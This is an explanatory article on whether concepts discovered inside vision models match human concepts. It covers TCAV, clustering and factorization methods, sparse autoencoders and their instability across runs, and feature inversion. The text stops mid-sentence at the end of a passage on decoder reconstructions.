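# Do the concepts found inside vision models match human concepts? Clustering, feature inversion and the limits of human evaluation

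## Clusters, pictures and names: what a concept-level explanation consists of

A concept-level explanation describes what an image-recognition model has learned in units larger than pixels, such as wheels, fur, stripes or lettering. Methods for producing these explanations are part of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Early methods checked a model for concepts that a person had chosen beforehand. Many newer ones sort the model's internal numbers into groups and turn each group into pictures, which a person or a program then names. Researchers disagree about how well these names fit, partly because they define a good fit differently.

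### Layers, activation vectors and directions

A neural network for images is a chain of processing steps called layers. The first layer takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and a classifier's last layer gives a probability for each class. Each hidden layer in between computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a hidden layer's output as a cube. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or feature detector. Each number in the cube is an activation, the strength of one detector's response at one position. The activations of all channels at one position form that position's activation vector. Flattening the cube, or averaging it over positions, gives an activation vector for the whole image.

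An activation vector is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector, often hundreds or thousands. Images that a layer represents similarly lie close together there. A direction in this space assigns a weight to each channel, such as a large weight to channel 12, a smaller one to channel 80 and a small negative one to channel 301. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which measures how far the image lies along that direction. In the simplest case, all the weight is on one channel, and the direction corresponds to a single neuron.

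Researchers look beyond single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. This is possible because, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes*, a space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

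Most of the models that researchers study this way have one of two designs. Convolutional networks, such as the well-known ResNet50, GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, run the same small detectors at every position in the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. From the first layer on, the model can combine information from any of the patches. Both designs produce an activation vector for each location, so much the same interpretability methods work on both.

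CLIP, a model from OpenAI, pairs an image network with a text network. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image–text pairs, so that an image and its own text get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. CLIP can therefore score how well a word suits a picture, so it is often used to name concepts. DINOv2, from Meta, is a family of vision transformers that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained on 142 million images without labels or text, so the training attached no words to any groupings it formed. Part of the training teaches the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image.

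### Why heatmaps were not enough

Before concept-based explanations, the standard explanation of an image classifier was a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which colours the pixels that most affected the output. A heatmap shows which part of the image mattered, but the viewer has to guess what about that part mattered. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a photo of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. The heatmap marks part of the photo but doesn't explain the mistake. When they broke the network's activations into concepts, the two most influential ones looked to them like dirt and ski trousers. Dirt is common in photos of shovels, and people often wear ski trousers to clear snow from a drive.

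*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows how poorly people can judge from heatmaps alone what a network relies on. The researchers trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture, and varied how often the word was correct. They then tested the networks on photos without the word, which showed roughly whether each network relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people studied heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones.

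That result came from one artificial setting with two kinds of heatmap. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later tested 1,150 participants in three more realistic scenarios and found that how much heatmaps helped varied widely between them. They concluded that people needed a different kind of information, not just more refined heatmaps.

### Concepts that a person supplies

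Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in which a person supplies the concept as pictures. To test "striped", the analyst gathers photos of striped things and random photos, runs both sets through the network and collects the activation vectors from one layer. A simple classifier then finds a flat boundary in activation space that separates the striped images from the random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

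The next step is to find out whether this direction matters for a class, say zebra. Take a zebra photo, shift its activation vector a tiny way along the concept activation vector, and check whether the network's zebra score goes up or down. Write f(x) for the activation vector of image x, h for the rest of the network, which turns that vector into the zebra score, and v for the concept activation vector, scaled to length one. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is then

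S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

which is the slope of the score in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is greater than zero. If the zebra score would rise for 85 out of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.85. Only the sign counts, so a concept that raises every image's score by a hair gets a perfect 1.

A random set of pictures also yields a vector with a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" failed this test as an explanation of zebras. Many of the results that passed are unsurprising, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

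The check does not catch a vector that consistently represents the wrong thing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how easily this happens in a ResNet50. They trained a classifier for "horse", collected images without horses that it nevertheless classed as horse, and trained a second classifier to pick out those images, with no horses in its training examples. Across 148 concepts, classifiers built this way still detected the target concept with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Much of a "horse" vector may therefore represent fields and fences. This is a problem for TCAV because the label was supposed to be reliable, since a person had chosen it and provided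 the examples.

### Concepts that the model supplies

Another limit of TCAV is that analysts learn only about concepts they thought to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, objected that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. In their own results, for example, the most important concept for the class "basketball" in Inception-V3 was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

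The ACE method takes its candidate concepts from the model's own activations. A discovered concept is whatever such a method proposes as one unit of meaning, before anyone names it. It may be a cluster of activation vectors, a direction, or a subspace (several directions taken together).

An explanation by discovery has three steps: grouping the activations, showing each group and naming it. For police vans, ACE cuts photos into segments and clusters those whose activation vectors lie close together, so that tyres end up in one group, pieces of "Police" lettering in another and asphalt in a third. It then displays a few segments from each group beside the photos they came from. A reader who sees a row of black rubber rings names the group "tyre". Ghorbani and colleagues chose the names in the published figures and describe them as their subjective interpretation. ACE also computes a TCAV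 score for each group, and on their account the tyre and the lettering matter for recognising a police van, while the asphalt does not.

Later methods mostly keep this order but change how the steps are done. Some generate pictures to display instead of choosing existing ones. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) distinguishes feature visualization, which makes an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, from feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from a given set of activations. Software can also name the concepts in place of the reader. *DisParQ* (2026) learns concepts for parts of objects without any text, then retrieves a name for each from a fixed vocabulary.

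Any of the three steps can fail even when the other two succeed. Grouping fails when one group contains several different things. Fel and colleagues argue that this is common near the end of a classifier, where the network merges everything that belongs to one class. The pictures then accurately show a mixture, and any name describes only part of it. Grouping can also split too finely, as when ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts. "Ocean" is a correct name for each, and Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently.

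The images chosen to illustrate a group can be misleading even when the group itself is sound. Researchers usually show the few images that activate a unit most strongly, which are extreme cases. If a neuron has several functions, its top images may also mix them, so *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters those images first and names each cluster separately.

Naming can fail even when the group is clean and the pictures are clear, because the language may lack a word for the concept. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which appear to differ in droopiness, length and surroundings. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that calling them all "floppy ear" loses these differences. Its other example is the column of shimmering light that the sun makes on rippling water, a familiar sight that has no good short name in English.

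### Four meanings of "match"

Asking whether a discovered concept matches a human one can mean asking whether its examples look alike, whether people agree on a name for it, whether that name accurately describes what the unit responds to, or whether the model uses the concept. A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence for a yes to the others.

Coherence is the degree to which the examples of a discovered concept look alike to people and unlike those of other concepts. In a study by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, 41 people matched highlighted image regions to one of five concepts from the same class. With an older method, MCD, participants marked about half of the concepts as recognisable but matched only 31% of the regions correctly, because the concepts resembled one another too closely. Regions can also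 look alike without sharing a meaning. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that route their decisions through a layer of concepts, separately scores whether a concept highlights similar regions across images and whether those regions share a single meaning.

Naming agreement is how often different people give the same discovered concept the same name, which is different from how confident they feel. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers and found that participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least. People can also agree on a wrong name, since a whole panel looking at the same nine pictures can make the same mistake.

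*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of how a test can miss an inaccurate name for a unit. A unit is anything in the network that gives one number per input, such as a neuron or a direction. Suppose a unit responds to pets, and the test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. "Animal" fits all three of those images, so a person who sees only them cannot tell that the name is too broad. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo would show this, but a display of top examples leaves them out. "Dog" is too narrow, but a test that uses only dog images would miss this, because every dog activates the unit. Only the cat shows the error, because it activates the unit and is not a dog.

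A correctly named concept may still play no part in the model's decision. Asphalt in the police-van photos would probably do well on all the criteria so far, since the patches look alike and most people would call them asphalt or road, but its TCAV score suggests that the classifier hardly needs it. An explanation that gave asphalt as the reason would lack faithfulness, which means accuracy about what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They were writing about language models, and they worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

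They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". That seems right for whether a network uses a concept, but not for coherence or naming agreement, which are facts about people. Thirty volunteers can establish that a set of segments looks like tyres, but finding out whether the network relies on tyres requires removing them and checking whether it still recognises the van.

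## How concepts are extracted from a model's activations

Concept discovery methods all start with an activation matrix, A. Each row is the activation vector for one piece of an image (a segment, crop or patch), and each column holds the activations of one channel in the chosen layer. The methods differ in how they divide the images and in what kind of pattern in A counts as a concept.

### Clustering image segments

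ACE works on one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues gave it 50 training photos per class. A simple segmentation algorithm cut each photo three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This yields about 7,250 segments per class. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and runs it through the network. In Inception-V3, the researchers recorded the activations at a late layer that offered a good compromise between textures and objects.

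K-means then sorts the activation vectors into 25 clusters. The algorithm starts with 25 centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also drops clusters that come from too few photos, such as a cluster of many pieces of the same lawn. ACE then computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's segments as the example pictures that a person would otherwise have to collect.

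The clusters look tidy partly because of this clean-up. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) objected that it is hard to tell how much information ACE loses when it discards segments, because the clusters can't easily be mapped back to the model's prediction. They wanted concepts that could be used to reconstruct the activations.

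### One problem under different constraints

Rebuilding the activations also gives a common description of the methods. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that k-means and its successors all approximate A by the product of two other tables:

A ≈ UV

V is the dictionary. It has one row per concept, and each row is a vector in activation space. U has one row per image piece and records how much of each concept the piece contains. Multiplying each concept's vector by its amount and adding up the results approximates the piece's activation vector. Every method fits U and V to make the squared error, ‖A − UV‖², small, where A contains the original activation vectors.

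Infinitely many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, because for any invertible matrix M, the tables UM and M⁻¹V have the same product as U and V. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which determines what can count as a concept.

To see the difference, suppose a layer has only two channels, one that responds to tyres and one that responds to grass. Patches with activations (4,0) and (3,1) are mostly tyre, those with (0,4) and (1,3) are mostly grass, and one with (2,2) shows a tyre standing in grass.

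K-means allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros everywhere else, so each patch is an instance of exactly one concept, and each concept is the centre of a cluster. The four purer patches give centres at (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5), and the mixed patch is equally far from both. If the mixed patch joins the tyre cluster, that cluster's centre moves to (3, 1) and the patch stays in it. The total squared error is then 5, the same as if the patch had joined the grass cluster. The random start may decide which cluster it joins, but in both cases the half-and-half patch is assigned wholly to one concept.

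Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) only requires that U and V contain no negative numbers. With NMF, a concept is a direction, and a patch can contain several concepts in different amounts. If the dictionary is (4,0) for tyre and (0,4) for grass, the mixed patch (2,2) is half of each concept, (3,1) is three quarters tyre and one quarter grass, and the reconstruction error is zero.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. It usually subtracts the average first, here (2,2). All five patches then lie on one line, so PCA needs only one concept, with tyre at the positive end, grass at the negative end and the mixed patch at zero. The fit is again perfect, but the concept is a contrast between tyre and grass, which is awkward to name. In the 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA may not treat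 a dog's head as important if it appears in every dog photo, because it then adds little variation.

They also compared PCA, NMF and k-means on ten ImageNet classes. In ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error (0.54), followed by NMF (0.57) and k-means (0.66). But when they extracted concepts from different subsets of the photos, PCA's concepts changed most, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. They thought NMF was a sensible compromise.

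### Non-negative factorization: ICE and CRAFT

ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, extracts concepts without segmenting the images. It builds A from the photos of one class, using the last convolutional layer's vector at each location as a row, and applies NMF to A. To show a concept, it picks the photos that contain the most of it and highlights the places where it is strong.

Because UV approximates A, Zhang and colleagues could replace A with UV, pass it through the rest of the network, and check how closely the predictions matched the original ones. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. More concepts gave a closer match. PCA did best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst.

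In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues went back to pieces of images but used rectangular crops. They worried that the grey filling in ACE distorts the activations, whereas modern networks often see crops during training. They also selected photos that the model had assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, because they wanted to explain the model and not the human labels. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions and then applies NMF.

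Some of the resulting concepts mix several things together. CRAFT splits these into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops where the concept is most present and factorizing their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues criticised ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. The criticism seems too strong. ICE puts the vectors from all positions into one table without recording where they came from, so the two kinds of grass should separate only if the network's activations for them differ.

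### Subspaces: MCD

A concept may also need more than one direction. The activations of tyre patches, for example, could vary with angle, tread and lighting, and so spread over a plane or a larger subspace. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace of any dimension.

To find the subspaces, MCD writes each activation vector as a weighted sum of as few other activation vectors as possible. The sum needs fewer vectors when they come from the same subspace as the original, even if they lie far from it, so the sums show which vectors belong together. A clustering algorithm uses these sums to group the vectors. PCA on each group then gives the basis directions, and a rule of thumb determines how many to keep. In the notation above, the rows of V now form blocks, one per concept.

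Whatever directions remain form a residual subspace, perpendicular to all the concepts. If the concepts do not overlap, an activation vector φ splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the residual:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_residual

In the last hidden layer, the score for a class is φ · w plus a constant, where w holds the class's weights. Each part φᵢ therefore contributes φᵢ · w, and these contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation. It would hold for any set of concepts, even a poor one, because the residual includes whatever the concepts miss. It is more informative to measure the share of the model's predictions that the concepts account for without the residual. Vielhaben and colleagues found that MCD reached a given share with fewer concepts than the one-dimensional methods did. This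 is partly because an MCD concept can contain many directions but still counts as one.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far usually work on one class and return a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can take in a whole dataset and return thousands. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of amounts z, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

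z = σ(aW + b)

â = zD

W and b are the encoder's learned weights and offsets. Each number in z belongs to one latent, and the matching row of D is that latent's direction. In the general formula, z is a row of U and D is V. σ sets negative values to zero, and in the popular TopK version it also sets all but the K largest values to zero. Older versions instead add a penalty on the sum of the values in z. Training adjusts W, b and D until â is close to a.

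SAEs can be trained in small batches with the same software used to train large neural networks, while standard k-means and NMF do not naturally allow small-batch training. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five vision models, generally with five times as many latents as the layer had channels. For DINOv2, the SAEs had 3,840 latents and trained on more than 250 million patch vectors in each of 50 passes through ImageNet. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the older methods.

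| Method | Constraint | What a concept is |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (k-means) | each row of U has a single 1 | a point, the centre of a cluster |
| PCA | the rows of V are perpendicular | a direction with a positive and a negative end |
| ICE and CRAFT (NMF) | no negative numbers in U or V | a direction with one end |
| MCD | the rows of V form blocks | a subspace |
| SAE | an encoder computes U, with few non-zero entries per row | a direction with one end, among thousands |

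The sparsity constraint can lead an SAE with more latents to split one concept into several. In the toy example, suppose the SAE may use only one latent for each patch. With two latents in total, it has to assign the mixed patch to either tyre or grass, much as k-means does. With five, it can give every patch its own direction and reduce the error to zero, so the patches (4,0) and (3,1), which previously shared a concept, now have one each.

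As a dictionary grows, one concept splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Reconstruction error can't be used to decide when to stop enlarging the dictionary, because the finer division fits at least as well. Something similar may explain why ACE found three kinds of ocean, all with similarly high TCAV scores.

### What the analyst decides

An analyst who runs any of these methods has already made several choices that affect which concepts come out.

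Extracting concepts requires choosing a layer of the model. Early layers respond more to textures and colours, and later ones more to objects. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several and chose the one that gave the best balance. Zhang and colleagues preferred the last layer because only linear steps follow it, so each concept has the same weight in every image. CRAFT moves to an earlier layer when a concept is unclear. All three approaches are reasonable, but they may produce different lists of concepts for a zebra.

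Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues replaced k-means with a clustering algorithm that sets the number itself, it typically returned 30 to 70 clusters per class, which they then had to merge. They settled on k-means with 25 clusters because it gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the number by how closely the rebuilt predictions match the original ones, but this favours more concepts, and people have to read them all.

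The way images are segmented limits which concepts can be found. ACE can only discover a concept that fits inside a segment, and its segmentation sometimes returns pieces that are meaningless or contain several things. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE may miss more abstract concepts, which do not correspond to a group of pixels. The choice of photos also affects the results. MCD can run on one class or on the whole training set, and a direction that is common in police-van photos may be too rare in the whole set to form a cluster.

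### Different runs, different concepts

Fixing all of these choices still doesn't guarantee a single answer. If we remove (4,0) and (0,4) from the toy example and apply NMF to the three remaining patches, the dictionary (4,0) and (0,4) fits them perfectly, but so does (3,1) and (1,3). The patch (3,1) is a quarter grass under the first dictionary and pure tyre under the second. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes this as a general problem, in which many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well and the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer a meaningful one.

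In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured how much an SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed. They trained the same kind of SAE four times on the same data, changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. That average is the stability score, and 1 means that the two dictionaries are identical.

On DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.54 and SAEs with the older penalty scored 0.71. Two variants of NMF scored about 0.93 but explained only 67% and 55% of the variation in the activations, against 90% for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a rerun. An average of 0.54 could also arise if every latent rotated by about 57 degrees between runs. Either way, a latent that someone labels in one run may have no close counterpart in the next.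 In one example, the second most important "rabbit" concept from one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its counterpart in another.

The proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, restricts the directions of its latents. Each direction must be a weighted average of typical activation vectors, in practice 32,000 k-means centres, though a relaxed version allows small departures. The relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability while explaining 89% of the variation. In a separate test with collages of known objects, it separated the objects with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK.

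The stability result has not held up well. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that all archetypal runs start from the same k-means centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 activations for rabbit photos, measuring the distance between dictionaries from different runs, where 0 means identical. Ordinary SAEs with random starts ended up 0.433 apart and archetypal SAEs 0.243. Ordinary SAEs that also started from the k-means centres ended up only 0.068 apart.

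The researchers then trained archetypal SAEs on a small language model from different starting points. The runs moved closer together, but after 50 million words and word fragments they were still about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The restriction seemed to make the runs converge more slowly.

The vision experiment covered a single class, and Brzozowski and Chung tried only one set of training settings. They make no claim about the method's other benefits, such as the collage result. But their main objection does not depend on those details. Running the same program twice with the same seed produces two identical dictionaries, so agreement is evidence about the model only if the runs start from different points and still produce similar dictionaries.

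Part of the instability may come from the encoder, which estimates all the amounts in a single step. Solving for the best amounts separately for each activation vector is slower but gives better estimates. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with this slower calculation and first tested it on artificial data with known true directions. A TopK SAE recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but with 12,288 directions the average fell to 0.18. The slower method recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

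On real vision and language models, it raised the agreement between dictionaries from different runs by 17.6% over the average of six kinds of SAE. Nobody knows the true directions in those models, but in the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true directions (a correlation of 0.90). Low agreement between runs may therefore also mean that a method is missing true directions.

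A plausible explanation of a latent does not show that the latent will reappear when the SAE is trained with a different seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a random, untrained copy. A far smaller share of latents reappeared across seeds on the untrained copy, yet unstable latents could still receive plausible explanations. Two latents with similar directions are not necessarily equivalent either, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether matched latents have the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this check at layer 11 than at layer 6.

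### Why SAEs break objects into pieces

Choi and colleagues drew each of their artificial activation vectors independently, whereas the patches of a photo are related. If one patch shows grass, the next one probably does too. A standard SAE does not use this relationship. It processes every patch separately, and shuffling the patches of an image does not change its training loss.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this is one reason why SAE concepts often look ragged. A latent for "grass" may be active on most of a lawn but miss some patches, where other latents are active instead. The researchers first checked that the activations have spatial structure. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image did, so a shared subject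 doesn't fully explain the structure.

Spatial-SAE divides the concept amounts for each patch into a smooth part and a local part. It estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone. The local part accounts for whatever is left over, such as an edge or a small object. The training loss penalises the smooth part for changing abruptly between neighbours, and the local part for staying the same.

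The researchers compared their method with four kinds of standard SAE on artificial images with known concepts, using 300 settings for each kind. Their method recovered the concepts better than two of the kinds in every setting, better than a third in almost every setting, and better than the fourth in about 85% of settings. The images were designed to have smooth regions, which likely gave the method some advantage, although the researchers deliberately did not generate them from the exact model behind it.

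A more telling test used DINOv2 and real photos whose regions people had outlined and labelled. The score for each label was the performance of the latent that detected it best, relative to that of a classifier trained on the labels. With TopK, the average score rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of whether patches in the same region have similar latent activations rose from 15.5 to 25.9, but the method trains for something close to this. A language model also rated the new latents as more consistent, but no people took part in the evaluation.

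The improvement makes the rebuilt activations somewhat less accurate, mostly in fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in their view, concepts do not depend on fine detail. Some concepts may, however, since Fel and colleagues show a DINOv2 concept in *Archetypal SAE* that is active only along the edges of petals. The local part of Spatial-SAE can represent such concepts, but the result for labelled regions cannot show how well it finds them, because a concept matches those labels better when it is active across the whole region.

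### Curved families of features

The standard methods also assume that a concept is a straight direction or a flat subspace. Some concepts, such as colour and temperature, have values that vary continuously, and a network may arrange these values along a curve. Researchers call this curved arrangement a manifold.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that in a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week lay around a loop, and those for colours formed a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. These curves also affected the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

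An SAE could represent such a curve compactly. A loop in a plane needs only a few latents whose directions span the plane, and the same few could be active for all seven days. Or the SAE could tile the curve, with each latent covering one stretch. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE at different sizes and sparsity levels. For each curve, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the curve these could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of latents a compact solution would need, because the SAEs had spread each curve over many partly redundant latents.

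For example, some of the latents for years were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others depended on the decade. No single latent represented "year", but together they encoded it.

Bhalla and colleagues think this also explains some of the instability between runs. A loop can be cut into seven arcs starting from any point, and all of these divisions are equally good. Two runs could therefore disagree about every latent and still describe the same loop. This explanation is more reassuring than that of Choi and colleagues, who see disagreement mainly as a sign of poor estimation. The two explanations are compatible, and distinguishing them would require comparing groups of latents across runs as well as individual latents.

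The groups are difficult to find because latents on the same curve may point in quite different directions. The researchers therefore looked at which latents tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered the groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for degrees of measurement uncertainty. They still regard it as a workaround, because many latents respond to several things, which blurs the pattern.

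These experiments used a language model, so they show what can happen in an SAE but not how often it happens in vision. But many visual properties vary continuously, such as the angle of a head or the colour of fur. If a network or a method divided such a range among several features, we would expect to see something like GoogLeNet's slightly different floppy-ear detectors. Someone who looks at the top pictures for one detector sees only part of the range, whereas most people would use the word "ear" for the whole group.

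## How feature inversion turns activations into pictures, and what the pictures can show

People need a way to see a discovered concept before they can name it. Photos that activate it strongly also contain much besides the concept. Feature inversion instead makes a new image from the activations. Ideally, that image would contain only what the activations record, but they don't determine much of the image, so the inversion method has to fill in the rest.

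### Searching for an image that fits

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a minimization problem. With f(x) again the activation vector of image x, and a the target activations, the reconstruction is the image x that makes

‖f(x) − a‖² + λR(x)

as small as possible. The first term measures how far the image's activations are from the target. R(x) is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, and λ is its weight. If the first term instead rewards a high activation of one chosen unit, the same search produces a feature visualization.

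The search starts from random noise. Each step calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. The penalty has two parts. One keeps pixel values within a normal range, and the other, called total variation, discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels, because photos consist mostly of smooth areas.

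Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, for 100 photos. The convolutional layers gave recognisable but increasingly fuzzy copies of the original. The last layer, which has only 1,000 numbers, gave something more like a collage. The reconstruction of a flamingo photo showed several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places and sizes, and repeated reconstructions differed from one another. Yet these pictures produced nearly the same last-layer activations as the original photos. The average error was 8.5%, where 100% is the average distance between the activations of two different photos.

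With a hundredth of the penalty, the error fell to 5.3%, but the results hardly resembled photos. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty weights partly by eye, to make the images visually meaningful. The pictures they show from the last layer are therefore not the ones that fit the activations best.

### Why many images fit

Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the network computes a single feature from them:

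f = x₁ + x₂

If the target is 4, every image whose two pixels add up to 4 fits perfectly, including (4,0), (2,2) and (0,4). A search without a penalty finds whichever one is closest to its starting point. From (3,0) it raises both pixels equally, because both affect the sum equally, and stops at (3.5, 0.5). From (0,3) it stops at (0.5, 3.5).

A penalty narrows the choice of images. For example, a penalty on the difference between the pixels, (x₁ − x₂)², leaves only (2, 2). A penalty can also move the feature value away from the target. With 0.5 × (x₁² + x₂²), which penalizes bright pixels, the best image is (1.6, 1.6), and its feature value is 3.2 instead of 4.

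Real networks discard far more information than this. An input image for AlexNet has 154,587 numbers, and the last layer reduces them to 1,000. Training also encourages a classifier to ignore whatever doesn't help it choose a class, such as the exact position of the flamingo. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, therefore describe inversion as a one-to-many mapping. Images that differ only in properties the network ignores have the same activations, so no inversion method can determine from those activations which image produced them.

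### Decoders that return an average

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the search with a decoder, a second network that turns activations into an image. They trained it on pairs of photos and activations to minimize the squared pixel error. The trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

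The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is an average:

E[x | f(x) = a]

This is the mean of all natural images that have the target activations, weighted by how common they are. In the toy example, if (4,0) and (0,4) are the only natural images with a sum of 4 and are equally common, the decoder returns (2,2), which has the right sum but is not a natural image. If the feature were instead the contrast between the pixels, |x₁ − x₂|, both natural images would have a contrast of 4, but their average would have a contrast of 0.

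Averaging blurs the pictures where the possible images differ and leaves them sharp where they agree, so the blur is informative. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this method on AlexNet and recovered colours and the rough positions of large objects even from the last layer. When they recoloured a photo of a red apple green or blue, the reconstructions had the right colour. Most of that information was in the small scores for unlikely classes rather than the five highest scores.

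Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers lost both colour and position. The two results are compatible because the methods allow different images. If unnatural images are allowed, an image with the wrong colours can still match the activations closely, whereas among natural photos the same activations may nearly always go with one colour. Whether a layer "contains" colour therefore depends partly on which images we consider possible.

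The decoder also adds things that the activations do not contain. In another test, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed simple edge descriptors from greyscale copies of photos and trained a decoder to produce the colour originals. It often coloured grass, trees, sky and sea correctly, but it left some areas grey and occasionally used a wrong colour. The green of the grass could only have come from the training photos, but a viewer could not tell this from the picture alone.

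The same two researchers produced sharper pictures in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). They added a term that compares the activations of the reconstruction and the original, and an adversarial term, in which another network learns to tell reconstructions from photos while the decoder learns to fool it. The paper gives errors both in pixels and in activations for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, with 100% meaning no better than a random photo:

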